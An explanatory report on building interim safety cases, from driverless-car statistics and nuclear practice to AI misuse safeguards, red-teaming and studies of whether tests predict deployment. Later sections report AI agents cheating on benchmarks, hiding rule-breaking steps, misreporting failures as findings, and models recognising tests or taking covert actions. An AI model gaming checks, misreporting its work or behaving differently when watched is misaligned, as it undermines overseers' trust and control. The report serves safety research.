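Some indicators are hard to measure because the safeguard changes what happens next. If a monitor brakes the car and it hits nothing, the braking may have prevented a collision or been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, explain that engineers must reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, usually by simulation. They also show that records that count failures without giving their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when analysts try to use them cautiously.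 In their example, a monitor makes four errors in 50,000 decisions, two false alarms and two missed hazards. If the log recorded only the total, analysts could not distinguish this monitor from one that missed four hazards.

### Using a clean record to justify expansion

Companies usually start with a few vehicles and add more if nothing goes wrong. How fast they can safely expand depends on how good their reasons were for trusting the system at the start. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, begin with a safety argument that might be wrong. Let P be the probability that the argument is right, q the accident probability per trip if it is right, and r the worst plausible accident probability if it is wrong. The chance of an accident on the next trip is then at most

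P × q + (1 − P) × r

If we have 99% confidence in a claim of one accident per billion trips, and assume a worst case of one per thousand if the claim is wrong, the expected rate is about one accident per 100,000 trips. That is 10,000 times the claimed rate, and almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt. Lowering the claimed rate to one accident per trillion trips would make no practical difference unless the doubt also fell.

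Accident-free operation reduces the doubt because a very dangerous system would probably have had an accident already. A moderately dangerous system might not have, so after n clean trips the worst remaining possibility is an accident probability of roughly 1/n per trip. Someone who starts with 80% confidence in a claim of one accident per 100,000 trips needs about 1,000 clean trips to bring the upper bound on the probability of an accident on the next trip down to one in 10,000. Further clean trips keep lowering the bound, but never below the claimed rate.

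The 2022 paper asks how much further a system can operate before the risk becomes unacceptable, which it calls the "confidence horizon". In a simplified version, the company has good reason to be 90% sure that the system is safe enough for accidents to be negligible over the period in question. If it is not, let s be the chance that it would have got this far without an accident. For further operation equal to k times the operation so far, the probability of no accident is

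(0.9 + 0.1 × s¹⁺ᵏ) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × s)

Nobody knows s, so the table uses whichever value gives the lowest answer.

| Further operation | Probability of no accident is at least |
|---|---|
| One tenth of the operation so far | 99.6% |
| The same again | 97.4% |
| Ten times the operation so far | 92.7% |

With no operating record, the guarantee would be only 90%. The table supports gradual expansion, since each period without an accident justifies a longer one. But a larger fleet drives the permitted miles faster. If 100 cars have driven for a year without an accident, a fleet of 200 will drive the same distance again in six months.

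The method depends on how confident the company is at the start. Bishop and colleagues calculate that a company could reduce the 275 million miles to 69 million if it began with 90% confidence that its cars were a hundred times safer than the target. Such confidence is hard to justify for machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that very high confidence requires a near-complete understanding of how a system works, which they consider infeasible for learned components. They would surround those components with simpler systems that engineers can check by conventional methods. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) also describes separate safety systems as part of the solution. Such systems are only part of the solution because how well a monitor works depends on which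 mistakes the particular car makes.

A failure-free record is also weaker evidence after the software or the surroundings change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle that moves to a setting with fewer adverse situations and completes 200 scenarios there without failure. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises confidence from 0.844 to only about 0.899, and more scenarios from that setting would add very little.

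### Severity, reporting and detection

Many people object that minor accidents may have different causes from severe ones. Carrier Management (2026) reports that in fleets tracked by Lytx, a company that sells vehicle-tracking systems, severe crashes per mile fell by 4% in 2025, while minor collisions rose by 5% and low-severity incidents by 16%. Anyone who used the most common events to judge safety would have wrongly concluded that severe crashes were increasing.

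This is a good reason not to add up every small mishap. It is a weaker objection to the nuclear programme, which gives weight to an event only if a specific sequence of further failures could turn it into core damage. However, analysts can include only sequences they have thought of. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that many disasters result from unexpected interactions between components that are all working as specified, so there may be no component failure to report.

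A second problem is that people report more or less depending on what happens to them when they do. Suppose a workplace has 200 near misses every year and staff report half of them. If managers then promise a bonus for a low count and staff report only a quarter, the recorded number falls from 100 to 50 although the workplace is no safer. A campaign to encourage reporting could make the same workplace look twice as dangerous. Automatic recording, as in the 100-Car study, depends much less on people's willingness to report. Legal duties to report and independent inspections also help, but they leave gaps. One of the ten US nuclear precursors in 2024 had no operator report, and operators do not usually have to report the failure of a single part of a system that has a backup.

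A period with no recorded events may also mean that the monitoring is missing problems. If a monitoring system catches only a fraction d of events, n trials with no recorded event give an upper bound on the event rate of about 3/(n × d). If the system catches one event in five, it therefore takes five times as many trials with no recorded event to support the same bound as it would if the system caught every event. Records of AI incidents have the same limitation, because a developer can count only the incidents that someone notices.

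Some faults stay hidden until the equipment is needed. At the Catawba nuclear plant, a failed controller for an emergency generator's ventilation left a safety function impaired for 274 days, according to the NRC's report for 2024. The plant could have run normally throughout, because the generator is needed only when other power fails. Operators can look for such faults by running the equipment regularly. They can also measure d directly by staging harmless test events and counting how many the monitor detects, although real failures may be harder to detect than staged ones.

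## How an interim safety case for a deployed AI system is built

A safety case explains why a company's evidence, such as test results, incident counts and inspection reports, shows that the AI system it wants to release is safe enough to use. It sets out the reasoning so that other people can check it. An interim safety case does this while some of the evidence is still missing.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

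*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the claims, evidence and arguments in a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the filters block 98% of requests for help with a cyberattack". Evidence is material that establishes facts, such as a test in which people sent 1,000 harmful requests and the filters stopped 980. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. In this example, the argument might be that the test requests resemble those real attackers will send, and that the testers tried as hard as attackers will.

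Engineers split a broad claim into narrower ones until they reach claims that evidence can support directly. Where there is no evidence yet, they have to make assumptions. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), guidance for projects at the UK Ministry of Defence, says that an early case will contain several assumptions. It calls for people who know the subject to review them well before the case itself is reviewed.

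The argument is the part of a safety case that authors most often neglect. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, describes safety cases with hundreds of pages of failure analysis and little explanation of how it relates to the safety objectives. An organisation can therefore have a safety case document without a convincing argument that its system is safe. Kelly also wants every case to state its context, including how long the system will be in use, because almost anything is dangerous if misused.

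The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) trace how other British industries followed after their own disasters: offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion, the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham rail crash, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire. Before these changes, regulators mostly wrote detailed rules, and operators claimed to be safe because they followed them. With safety cases, the regulator sets a goal and the operator has to show how its system meets it. This suits technology that changes faster than rules can, but the operator writes the argument in its own favour.

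In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, even though the aircraft had a safety case. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) attributes the fire to leaking fuel that touched a hot pipe. The official review of the accident warned that safety cases can become paperwork that does little for safety.

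### Provisional safety cases in other industries

British Defence Standard 00-55 uses the term "interim safety case" for a stage of design rather than deployment. *Building a preliminary safety case* explains that the standard calls for a preliminary case once engineers have settled the software's requirements, an interim case after the initial design and early checks, and an operational case after that.

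The safety cases for Britain's ageing nuclear reactors are a closer parallel to a provisional case for a system in use, though the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) does not call them interim. The reactor cores consist of graphite bricks, which crack with age. Enough cracking could obstruct the control rods or the flow of cooling gas. NEI Magazine reported that an earlier safety case for two stations set a limit of 20% cracking, so how long each reactor could run depended on what inspectors found at each shutdown.

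At one of those stations, Hunterston B, ONR (2020) let Reactor 3 restart and run until its core reached a total output of 16.425 terawatt-days, about six months of further operation. The assessment had taken more than two years. ONR said the operator's case for Reactor 4 covered only four months. At two other stations, Heysham 2 and Torness, ONR described a case that was valid up to 16.5 terawatt-days. ONR's *Review and Consideration of EC 371321/371221* (2024) assesses the new safety case that the operator needed to run the reactors for longer.

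These limits depend on how much the operator uses the reactor rather than on the date, which makes sense because use wears out the core. The operator also has to produce a new safety case, or its permission ends. Many of the cancer drugs approved on early evidence stayed on the market for years because their approval continued unless someone acted to end it.

When a project has to go ahead with incomplete safety information, the defence guidance, ASEMS, allows it to proceed with "caveats", such as temporary limits on use. The person responsible must work out how to tell users about the limits, how to enforce them, whether they create new hazards, and whether several limits could interact badly. The guidance also warns against rushing this to meet a deadline.

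### How AI developers and lawmakers have taken up the idea

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) made safety cases part of its research in 2024. It argued that tests of a model's abilities were enough for the models of the time, which could not yet cause certain severe harms, but that more capable models would need other kinds of argument. Nobody could yet write a full safety case for those models, so AISI planned "sketches" of the argument and evidence that a particular safety method would need. It noted that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had included safety cases in their plans for more capable models.

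*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's plan, describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. An inability case rests on evidence that the model cannot help with the harmful task. Once a model can help, the developer has to argue instead that its safeguards keep people from using that ability.

Companies set out what they will do in policies often called frontier safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Under these criteria, a company that has released a system should keep checking that its safeguards work, compare measurements with thresholds set in advance, and pause if it cannot meet those thresholds. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below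 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may do more or less in practice than its framework requires.

These documents have some legal force. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use internally, and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of the framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what would count as a violation. For example, it would be hard to fine a company for not pausing if it had promised only to "consider" a pause.

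### A published example: safeguards against misuse

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration that includes AISI, presents a safety case for an imaginary company. The company's AI assistant is capable enough to help a novice cause large-scale harm, so the company cannot use an inability case. It claims instead that, with safeguards, the assistant adds less than a set amount of expected harm, measured, for example, in deaths or financial damage per year.

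The case covers people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attacker first needs an account. They must then phrase requests so that the assistant answers despite its training to refuse, and so that separate AI filters block neither the request nor the answer. Too many suspicious requests lead to a ban, and identity checks make it hard to open another account. A jailbreak, which is a trick that gets round the safeguards, may not work for long, because the company pays people to report jailbreaks and retrains its models against known ones every 24 hours. The attacker has to keep getting answers and then use them successfully in the real world.

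To measure the safeguards, the company hires a red team to try to defeat them. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to ask. The company records how long each red-teamer takes to get useful answers, and scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant would be without safeguards). Each red-teamer's results form a curve of requests answered against time spent.

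AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that testing all the safeguards together is often impractical. For example, if the company kept banning its red-teamers, they would have less time to look for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues therefore let the red-teamers continue after an offence that would have led to a ban, but add extra time to their recorded total. A second red team works out how much to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks.

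Red-teamers who do not try hard will make the safeguards look better than they are. The company therefore pays its contractors a bonus for getting answers, drops those who do much worse than the rest, and does not hire anyone who owns its shares. It also gives them some advantages over real attackers, such as letting them choose the easiest requests first.

### From hours of red-teaming to an estimate of harm

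A red-team result such as "40 hours per answer" does not reveal how much harm to expect. Clymer and colleagues convert it with what they call an uplift model. Let a be the number of attempts per year, D the average damage from a successful attempt, and p(t) the probability that an attempt succeeds if the attacker spends time t on it. Then

expected harm per year = a × D × average of p(t) over the times that attackers are willing to spend

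The company calculates this with no assistant, with an unprotected assistant and with a protected one. The uplift is the expected harm with the protected assistant minus the expected harm with none. (The paper's formula for having no assistant contains the success curve for the unprotected one, evidently by mistake.)

In the model, safeguards protect people by slowing attackers down. If an attacker would need t days with the unprotected assistant and e more days to get the same answers past the safeguards, then

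p(t + e) with safeguards = p(t) without safeguards

Suppose there are 100 attempts a year, of which 80 last 60 days and 20 last 150 days. With the safeguards, work that would have taken 24 days takes 60, and work that would have taken 60 days takes 150. The probabilities below are invented.

| Assistant | Chance of success in 60 days | Chance of success in 150 days | Expected successes per year |
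|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1% | 0.2 |
| Without safeguards | 10% | 30% | 14 |
| With safeguards | 0.5% | 10% | 2.4 |

The safeguards reduce the uplift from 13.8 successful attacks a year to 2.2. The 20 most persistent attackers account for 2 of the remaining 2.4 successes, so the estimate depends heavily on how many people would keep going for 150 days. Red-teaming cannot measure this number, so the company has to ask experts.

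Much of the rest of the case also relies on expert judgement, which is the stated evidence that the assistant adds serious risk by only one route, that the test requests are representative, and that the uplift model's assumptions are conservative. ASEMS ranks arguments from expert judgement below those that follow from direct evidence. Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is generally better than no model.

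### What the company does when the measurements change

Safeguards that work on the day of release may fail later, because many more people will be trying to defeat them. The imaginary company follows three policies. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. It keeps the red team working afterwards and lets it search social media and black markets for jailbreaks, as attackers would. If the estimate is on course to exceed the threshold, the company must strengthen the safeguards within a month or, in an extreme case, restrict access.

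To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a jailbreak that works for every request. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because attackers needed time to use the answers. If the company's month starts when it identifies the problem, the company has up to two months to notice it.

The simulation assumes that the jailbreak does not change the number of attempts. A widely publicised jailbreak could attract people who would not otherwise have tried, which would leave the company less time. The approach also does not work for harms that take only days or a few requests, which Clymer and colleagues leave as an open problem.

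### A worked case with one unmeasured link

A simpler calculation shows what happens when one link is unknown. Suppose that people make 1,000 attempts a year to misuse an AI system. Testing suggests that 2% of them, or 20, get past the filters, and that human reviewers miss half of those. Let r be the share of the remaining ten that ends in harm. Then

expected harms per year = 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 × r = 10r

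Nobody has measured r. If it could be anything from 0.001 to 0.1, the company would expect between one harm a century and one a year.

More testing of the filters would hardly help. If the 2% came from 20 successes in 1,000 test attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.3% to 3.1%. That interval spans a factor of less than 3, while the range for r spans a factor of 100. The company could spend its whole testing budget making the 2% figure more precise and still not know whether the system is safe enough.

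The calculation also assumes that filters and reviewers make unrelated mistakes. A request disguised well enough to fool the filters may also fool a reviewer. If everyone who beats the filters also escapes review, the estimate doubles to 20r, or 0.02 to 2 harms a year. The company can check this with little effort by testing its reviewers only on attempts that have already beaten the filters. Testing them on ordinary harmful requests would not show how often they miss the disguised ones.

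Now suppose the company will accept at most 0.1 expected harms a year. It would need r to be below 0.01, or below 0.005 if review adds nothing, and it cannot show either. But it could make up for the missing measurement by releasing the system to only a few people. With 50 attempts a year, one would get past the filters, and even if review missed it and r were 0.1, the expected harm would be 0.1 a year. This holds provided that the people who try to misuse the system are no more skilled than the company assumed.

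### Applying the conditions for predicting a final outcome

Both a misuse safety case and a theory-based evaluation involve splitting the route to a final outcome into steps and testing them one by one. Clymer and colleagues do not draw this comparison, which is inferred from how the two methods work.

A safety case is in one respect easier to make than an evaluation of a job-training programme. The evaluator has to confirm every step on a causal route, whereas the company has to reliably block only one step of an attack, because the attacker needs them all to work. But the company must also show that attackers have no other route, which is why Clymer and colleagues make that a separate claim near the top of their case.

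The table applies the earlier conditions for predicting a final outcome, with the safeguards as the intervention and less harm as the outcome.

| Condition | What it means for misuse safeguards | What the company can check early |
|---|---|---|
| Caused step | The safeguards themselves stop or delay attackers | Red-team results with and without the safeguards |
| Genuine link | Stopping or delaying attackers prevents harm | Very little, except through expert judgement and harmless substitute tasks |
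| No serious side path | The safeguards do not increase danger in another way, for example by driving attackers to an unmonitored model | Whether banned users turn up elsewhere |
| Matching effects | The safeguards stop the attackers who are most likely to succeed | Results for the most skilled red-teamers |
| Comparability | Testers, requests and safeguards resemble those in real use | Test requests against real attempts that the filters caught |
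| Persistence | The safeguards keep working as jailbreaks spread | Repeated tests after release |
| No gaming | The company has not tuned the safeguards to its own test | New testers and new requests |

Estimates of r need to account for matching effects. In the worked case, the people behind the ten attempts out of 1,000 that get through have beaten two safeguards. They are probably more capable than most, so r should be higher for them than for a typical attacker. An expert who estimates r for a typical attacker will make the system look safer than it is.

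One piece of evidence in the example case may already need replacing. Clymer and colleagues argued in 2025 that the assistant behaves the same way in tests as in use because language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. A company would have to show that this is still true for each new model.

### What an interim case must add

A case with an unmeasured link can still justify a limited release, but its authors have to state the limits and what will end the permission. The practices of the nuclear and defence industries suggest five additions. For the worked case, they might look like this:

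- The scope is a pilot for verified business customers, with no more than 50 misuse attempts expected per year.
- The unconfirmed links are the share of successful evasions that ends in harm, and whether reviewers catch attempts that have beaten the filters.
- The indicators are the number of attempts the filters log, and a monthly test in which staff make 500 staged attempts. The test fails if 17 or more get past the filters.
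- The case expires after six months, at the 25th logged attempt, or when anyone changes the model or the safeguards, whichever comes first.
- The fallback is to move the pilot customers to an older model that lacks the dangerous ability.

The staged attempts are necessary because the log contains only what the filters catch, so the log would get shorter if the filters got worse. If the true rate is 2%, about 10 of the 500 staged attempts should get through, and 17 or more would get through by chance in about 3% of months. If the rate doubled to 4%, at least 17 would get through in nearly 80% of months. A threshold lower than 17 would catch more failures but also cause more false alarms. As with the safety performance indicators for driverless cars, a breach of the threshold would show that a particular claim is probably false, and the company should decide in advance how to respond.

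An expiry date alone is not enough for an AI system's interim safety case. Lee and colleagues point out that many applications rely on a model that another company maintains and may change without notice. After such a change, the existing evidence applies to the earlier version of the system. ASEMS calls for a review after an accident, a new use or a change in the operating environment.

Limiting access to business customers can cause problems, because attackers may steal their accounts and reviewers may be less suspicious of a known customer. The company can switch off the model as a fallback, but it cannot take back answers the model has already given. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers practise their response before release.

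A safety case should name its unconfirmed links and explain how the company plans to deal with them. ONR's *Safety cases*, a guide for nuclear inspectors, says a case should identify its weaknesses and explain how the operator is dealing with any outstanding safety issue. Waiting to see whether the pilot causes harm would not be enough, because even on the worst assumptions, 25 attempts would lead to only 0.05 expected harms. The pilot would probably end without any harm whether r was 0.001 or 0.1, so the company should not treat that result as a reason to open the system to everyone. It needs other evidence about r, such as supervised studies in which novices attempt harmless tasks of similar difficulty.

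### Criticism from safety engineers

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. They mainly object that AI developers build a model first and then justify its release by saying that tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and testing is only one part of the argument for its safety. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to start the case before training and to include decisions such as how to train a model so that it is less able to help with weapons.

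They also criticise how some AI safety cases are built. In one published template, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. Some definitions of harm count only catastrophes with thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, which leaves it unclear when a known flaw becomes a hazard. Habli and colleagues had already complained in 2025 that these cases deal with a model's abilities apart from any particular setting where people will use it.

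The misuse example answers part of this criticism. Clymer and colleagues describe a safety case as an ongoing process rather than a certificate, and testing continues for as long as the assistant is in use. But the criticism is right that their case contains little about decisions made before and during training. Such decisions could provide evidence about the link that is hardest to measure. If a model never learned the dangerous material, an attacker who beats every safeguard still gets little help, so r is low. Clymer and colleagues mention removing harmful data before training, but they consider it an open question how well this works.

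Feakins and colleagues also argue that AI researchers cannot cite other industries' experience as a reason to write safety cases if they do not use those industries' methods. That is logical, but the experience is weaker support than it sounds. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that no robust evidence shows that safety cases make industries safer, and that people adopt them because they seem sensible.

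### The worry that a case gathers only supporting evidence

Someone assigned to argue that a system is safe may stop looking for signs that it is not. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has said that writing safety cases has bad "epistemic effects", meaning it harms people's judgement, and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues also object that a developer needs only one convincing case, after which "testing can stop".

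Feakins and colleagues reply that both objections describe bad safety cases. In their field, authors collect evidence about risks throughout development, and evaluation continues until the system goes out of service. Official guidance is consistent with this. Under ASEMS, projects should keep trying to refute their own safety case and take the system out of service if the counter-evidence is serious enough. ONR asks for a balanced account of strengths, weaknesses and uncertainty. AISI adds that a red team's failure to break a safeguard is good evidence only if the team was capable and had a strong incentive to succeed.

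These replies describe how people should write safety cases, but the Nimrod's safety case shows that they do not always do so. An AI company that writes its own case usually wants to release the system. A favourable case is weak evidence if the company would have produced one whether or not the system was safe. Readers can learn more from a case if the company committed to its tests and thresholds beforehand and published the failures too.

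Another remedy is to have someone else argue that the system is dangerous. In 2024 Clymer and three co-authors proposed that reviewers read such an argument, called a "risk case", alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the people who invented risk cases meant them to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. That history is a reason to be cautious about the format, but the ministry still asks in its guidance for attempts to refute a safety case. People who do not depend on the product's release are more likely to make a serious attempt.

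## Experiments and field data on the links in AI safety cases

The conclusion of a safety case for an AI system depends on how well measurements made before release predict what happens afterwards. Researchers have begun to check this, mostly in studies from 2025 and 2026 that usually test one link in the case at a time.

### From benchmark scores to real work

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI models. In a safety case, developers can use a low score as evidence that a model is unable to do something dangerous, and this claim is safer if the benchmark exaggerates what models can do. They can also use a high score as evidence that an AI reviewer will catch attempts at misuse, but then an exaggerated score makes the system look safer than it is.

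Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index in November 2026, and that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a test of these two models and four others on tasks that Epoch's staff do. Graders marked the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of an employee. None of the six models met that standard. Astra scored 65% on average and Fable scored 17 points higher, although the two are about equal on the index.

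The gap is less certain than it looks because there are few tasks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an earlier round in which Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short articles. In a set of that size, a 17-point gap could come from just two tasks that one model did almost perfectly and the other failed completely.

Still, the earlier round suggests that the index only loosely predicts performance on the work tasks. In October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 65% on those tasks, although Astra was ahead on the index. Both companies then released models with higher index scores. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's new model did much better on the work tasks than its predecessor, while the other company's did no better.

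Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, suggest some reasons. Benchmark designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them. In the October round, the models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding, than at work that required judgement. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A developer that let an AI system run its safety tests could get a similar false result.

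The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether an agent's work is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the index began. Agents still fail at most projects, but because the success rate has risen sixfold, a safety case that relies on agents being bad at real work needs frequent retesting.

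The evaluation group METR estimates how long a task AI can complete, measured by the time a person would need. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that projections from these estimates were far too high for real research. Inside OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI completed with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than projected. But company records can understate what AI can do, because employees may not give it the longest tasks it could manage.

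### From knowledge tests to laboratory work

A misuse safety case needs an estimate of how often people can use the answers they get from an AI system. Two studies from 2026 examined this for biology, using AI models from mid-2025. One tested novices on a computer and the other in a laboratory.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four benchmarks had results from experts working without AI, and novices with AI beat them on three. The samples were small, with 10 people doing the written questions and 47 doing the programming tasks.

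The AI models often did better alone than the novices did with their help. So the novices did not benefit from some of the models' knowledge, even before anyone had to handle equipment.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the laboratory study, a randomised trial with 153 participants. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, participants attempted five tasks that together modelled a complex procedure. All of them had the internet, and half also had the leading AI models with safety filters switched off. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks.

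| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for completing the core tasks | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Completed the core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the core task on which AI seemed to help most | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The forecasters, who were subject experts and people with a strong record of prediction, were much too optimistic about novices with AI. But only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial provides little evidence about how much AI helps. The confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes both no effect (a ratio of 1) and the forecasters' ratio of 2.25. It excludes a fourfold improvement like the one on the computer tests, although accuracy on questions and completion of laboratory work are different measures.

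The results for the intermediate steps were much more favourable. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. An evaluator who saw only these results might have concluded that AI was clearly helping people towards the final outcome.

Those 21 steps are weaker evidence than 21 independent successes would be. People reach a late step only by completing the earlier ones, so a group that gets more people started will tend to stay ahead for several steps. The same participants also worked on all the tasks, so an especially capable group would do well throughout. Using a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and tasks, the researchers estimated a benefit of 1.42 times for a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

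One explanation for the disappointing result is that laboratory work requires practical skill that text cannot teach. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Bad advice was also part of the problem. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, studied the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, though newer models were more accurate on the same questions.

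The trial's result may therefore not apply to models released in 2026. More accurate advice is only an intermediate outcome, and it does not show how many more novices would finish. The benchmarks may also need to change. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a test built on raw experimental data, because benchmarks based on images selected for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work.

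A new trial would still leave part of the link unmeasured. Participants in this trial had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials elsewhere, and did each task separately. Someone attempting the whole procedure alone would face further obstacles, but might also have more than eight weeks.

### From fewer failures in tests to safe behaviour in use

Developers train models not to deceive users or help with harmful requests, then test whether the training worked. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) examined how far an improvement on one set of tests carries over to others. They asked AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks, in small models that anyone can download.

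Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, apply it for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and receive scores on three to five benchmarks without seeing the test questions. Each score showed what share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method had closed. Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and then takes the root, so the agents could not succeed by improving only the easiest measure. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, while an ordinary average would give it 53%.

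For all ten problems, the agents' top-scoring method also improved the model's result on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced bad behaviour in almost all of the audits, where an AI auditor tried to provoke it in conversations of up to five turns. When agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, which supports the earlier argument for using several intermediate outcomes.

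The unseen benchmark was necessary because the winning method was chosen from roughly 150. If all of them were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best would still score about 2.6 standard deviations better than average. Chen and colleagues used the unseen benchmark to choose which leading method to audit, so the audits are the better test of that method.

Monitors caught agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, some wrote training data to imitate a benchmark, and others hid a step that broke the rules. Chen and colleagues excluded these runs, but could not exclude cheating that the monitors missed.

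These results show that an improvement can carry over from one test to another. Four links to safe use of a leading commercial model remain untested:

- Better behaviour in a short test leads to better behaviour with real users, on long tasks and with access to real tools.
- The improvement survives further training and new jailbreaks.
- Reducing the failures that have benchmarks also reduces those that do not.
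- Less bad behaviour leads to less harm.

In a first attempt on a large commercial model, Chen and colleagues had an AI agent train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 training examples, the trained model came close to the released model's scores on the ten problems. They caution that this does not establish how well the model behaves overall.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research could also contain mistakes that neither people nor AI systems notice, even if no AI system deliberately sabotages the work. Many research tasks have no clear criteria for success, so a flawed safety argument could look convincing. The agents in the ten-problem study had an easier job, because benchmarks measured whether a method worked. Their success is little evidence that they could judge whether the benchmarks measure the right thing.

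For models already in use, public evidence often consists of more test results. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* quotes Anthropic as saying that its latest models did as well as or better than recent ones on most measures of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend). Test results can differ sharply from users' impressions. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6% on one alignment benchmark, four times the previous best, but in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator thezvi wrote that it seemed "pretty misaligned" and too eager to please automated graders. One writer's impression is weak evidence, but it is a reason to check what the benchmark rewards. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, in which Astra asked for permission and protected personal data.

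### Models that recognise a test

A model might also behave well because it detects that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one of each, the best model would have rated the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. These results don't show whether models notice tests without being asked, or whether they behave differently when they do.

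In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, also from 2025, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions less common. They could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

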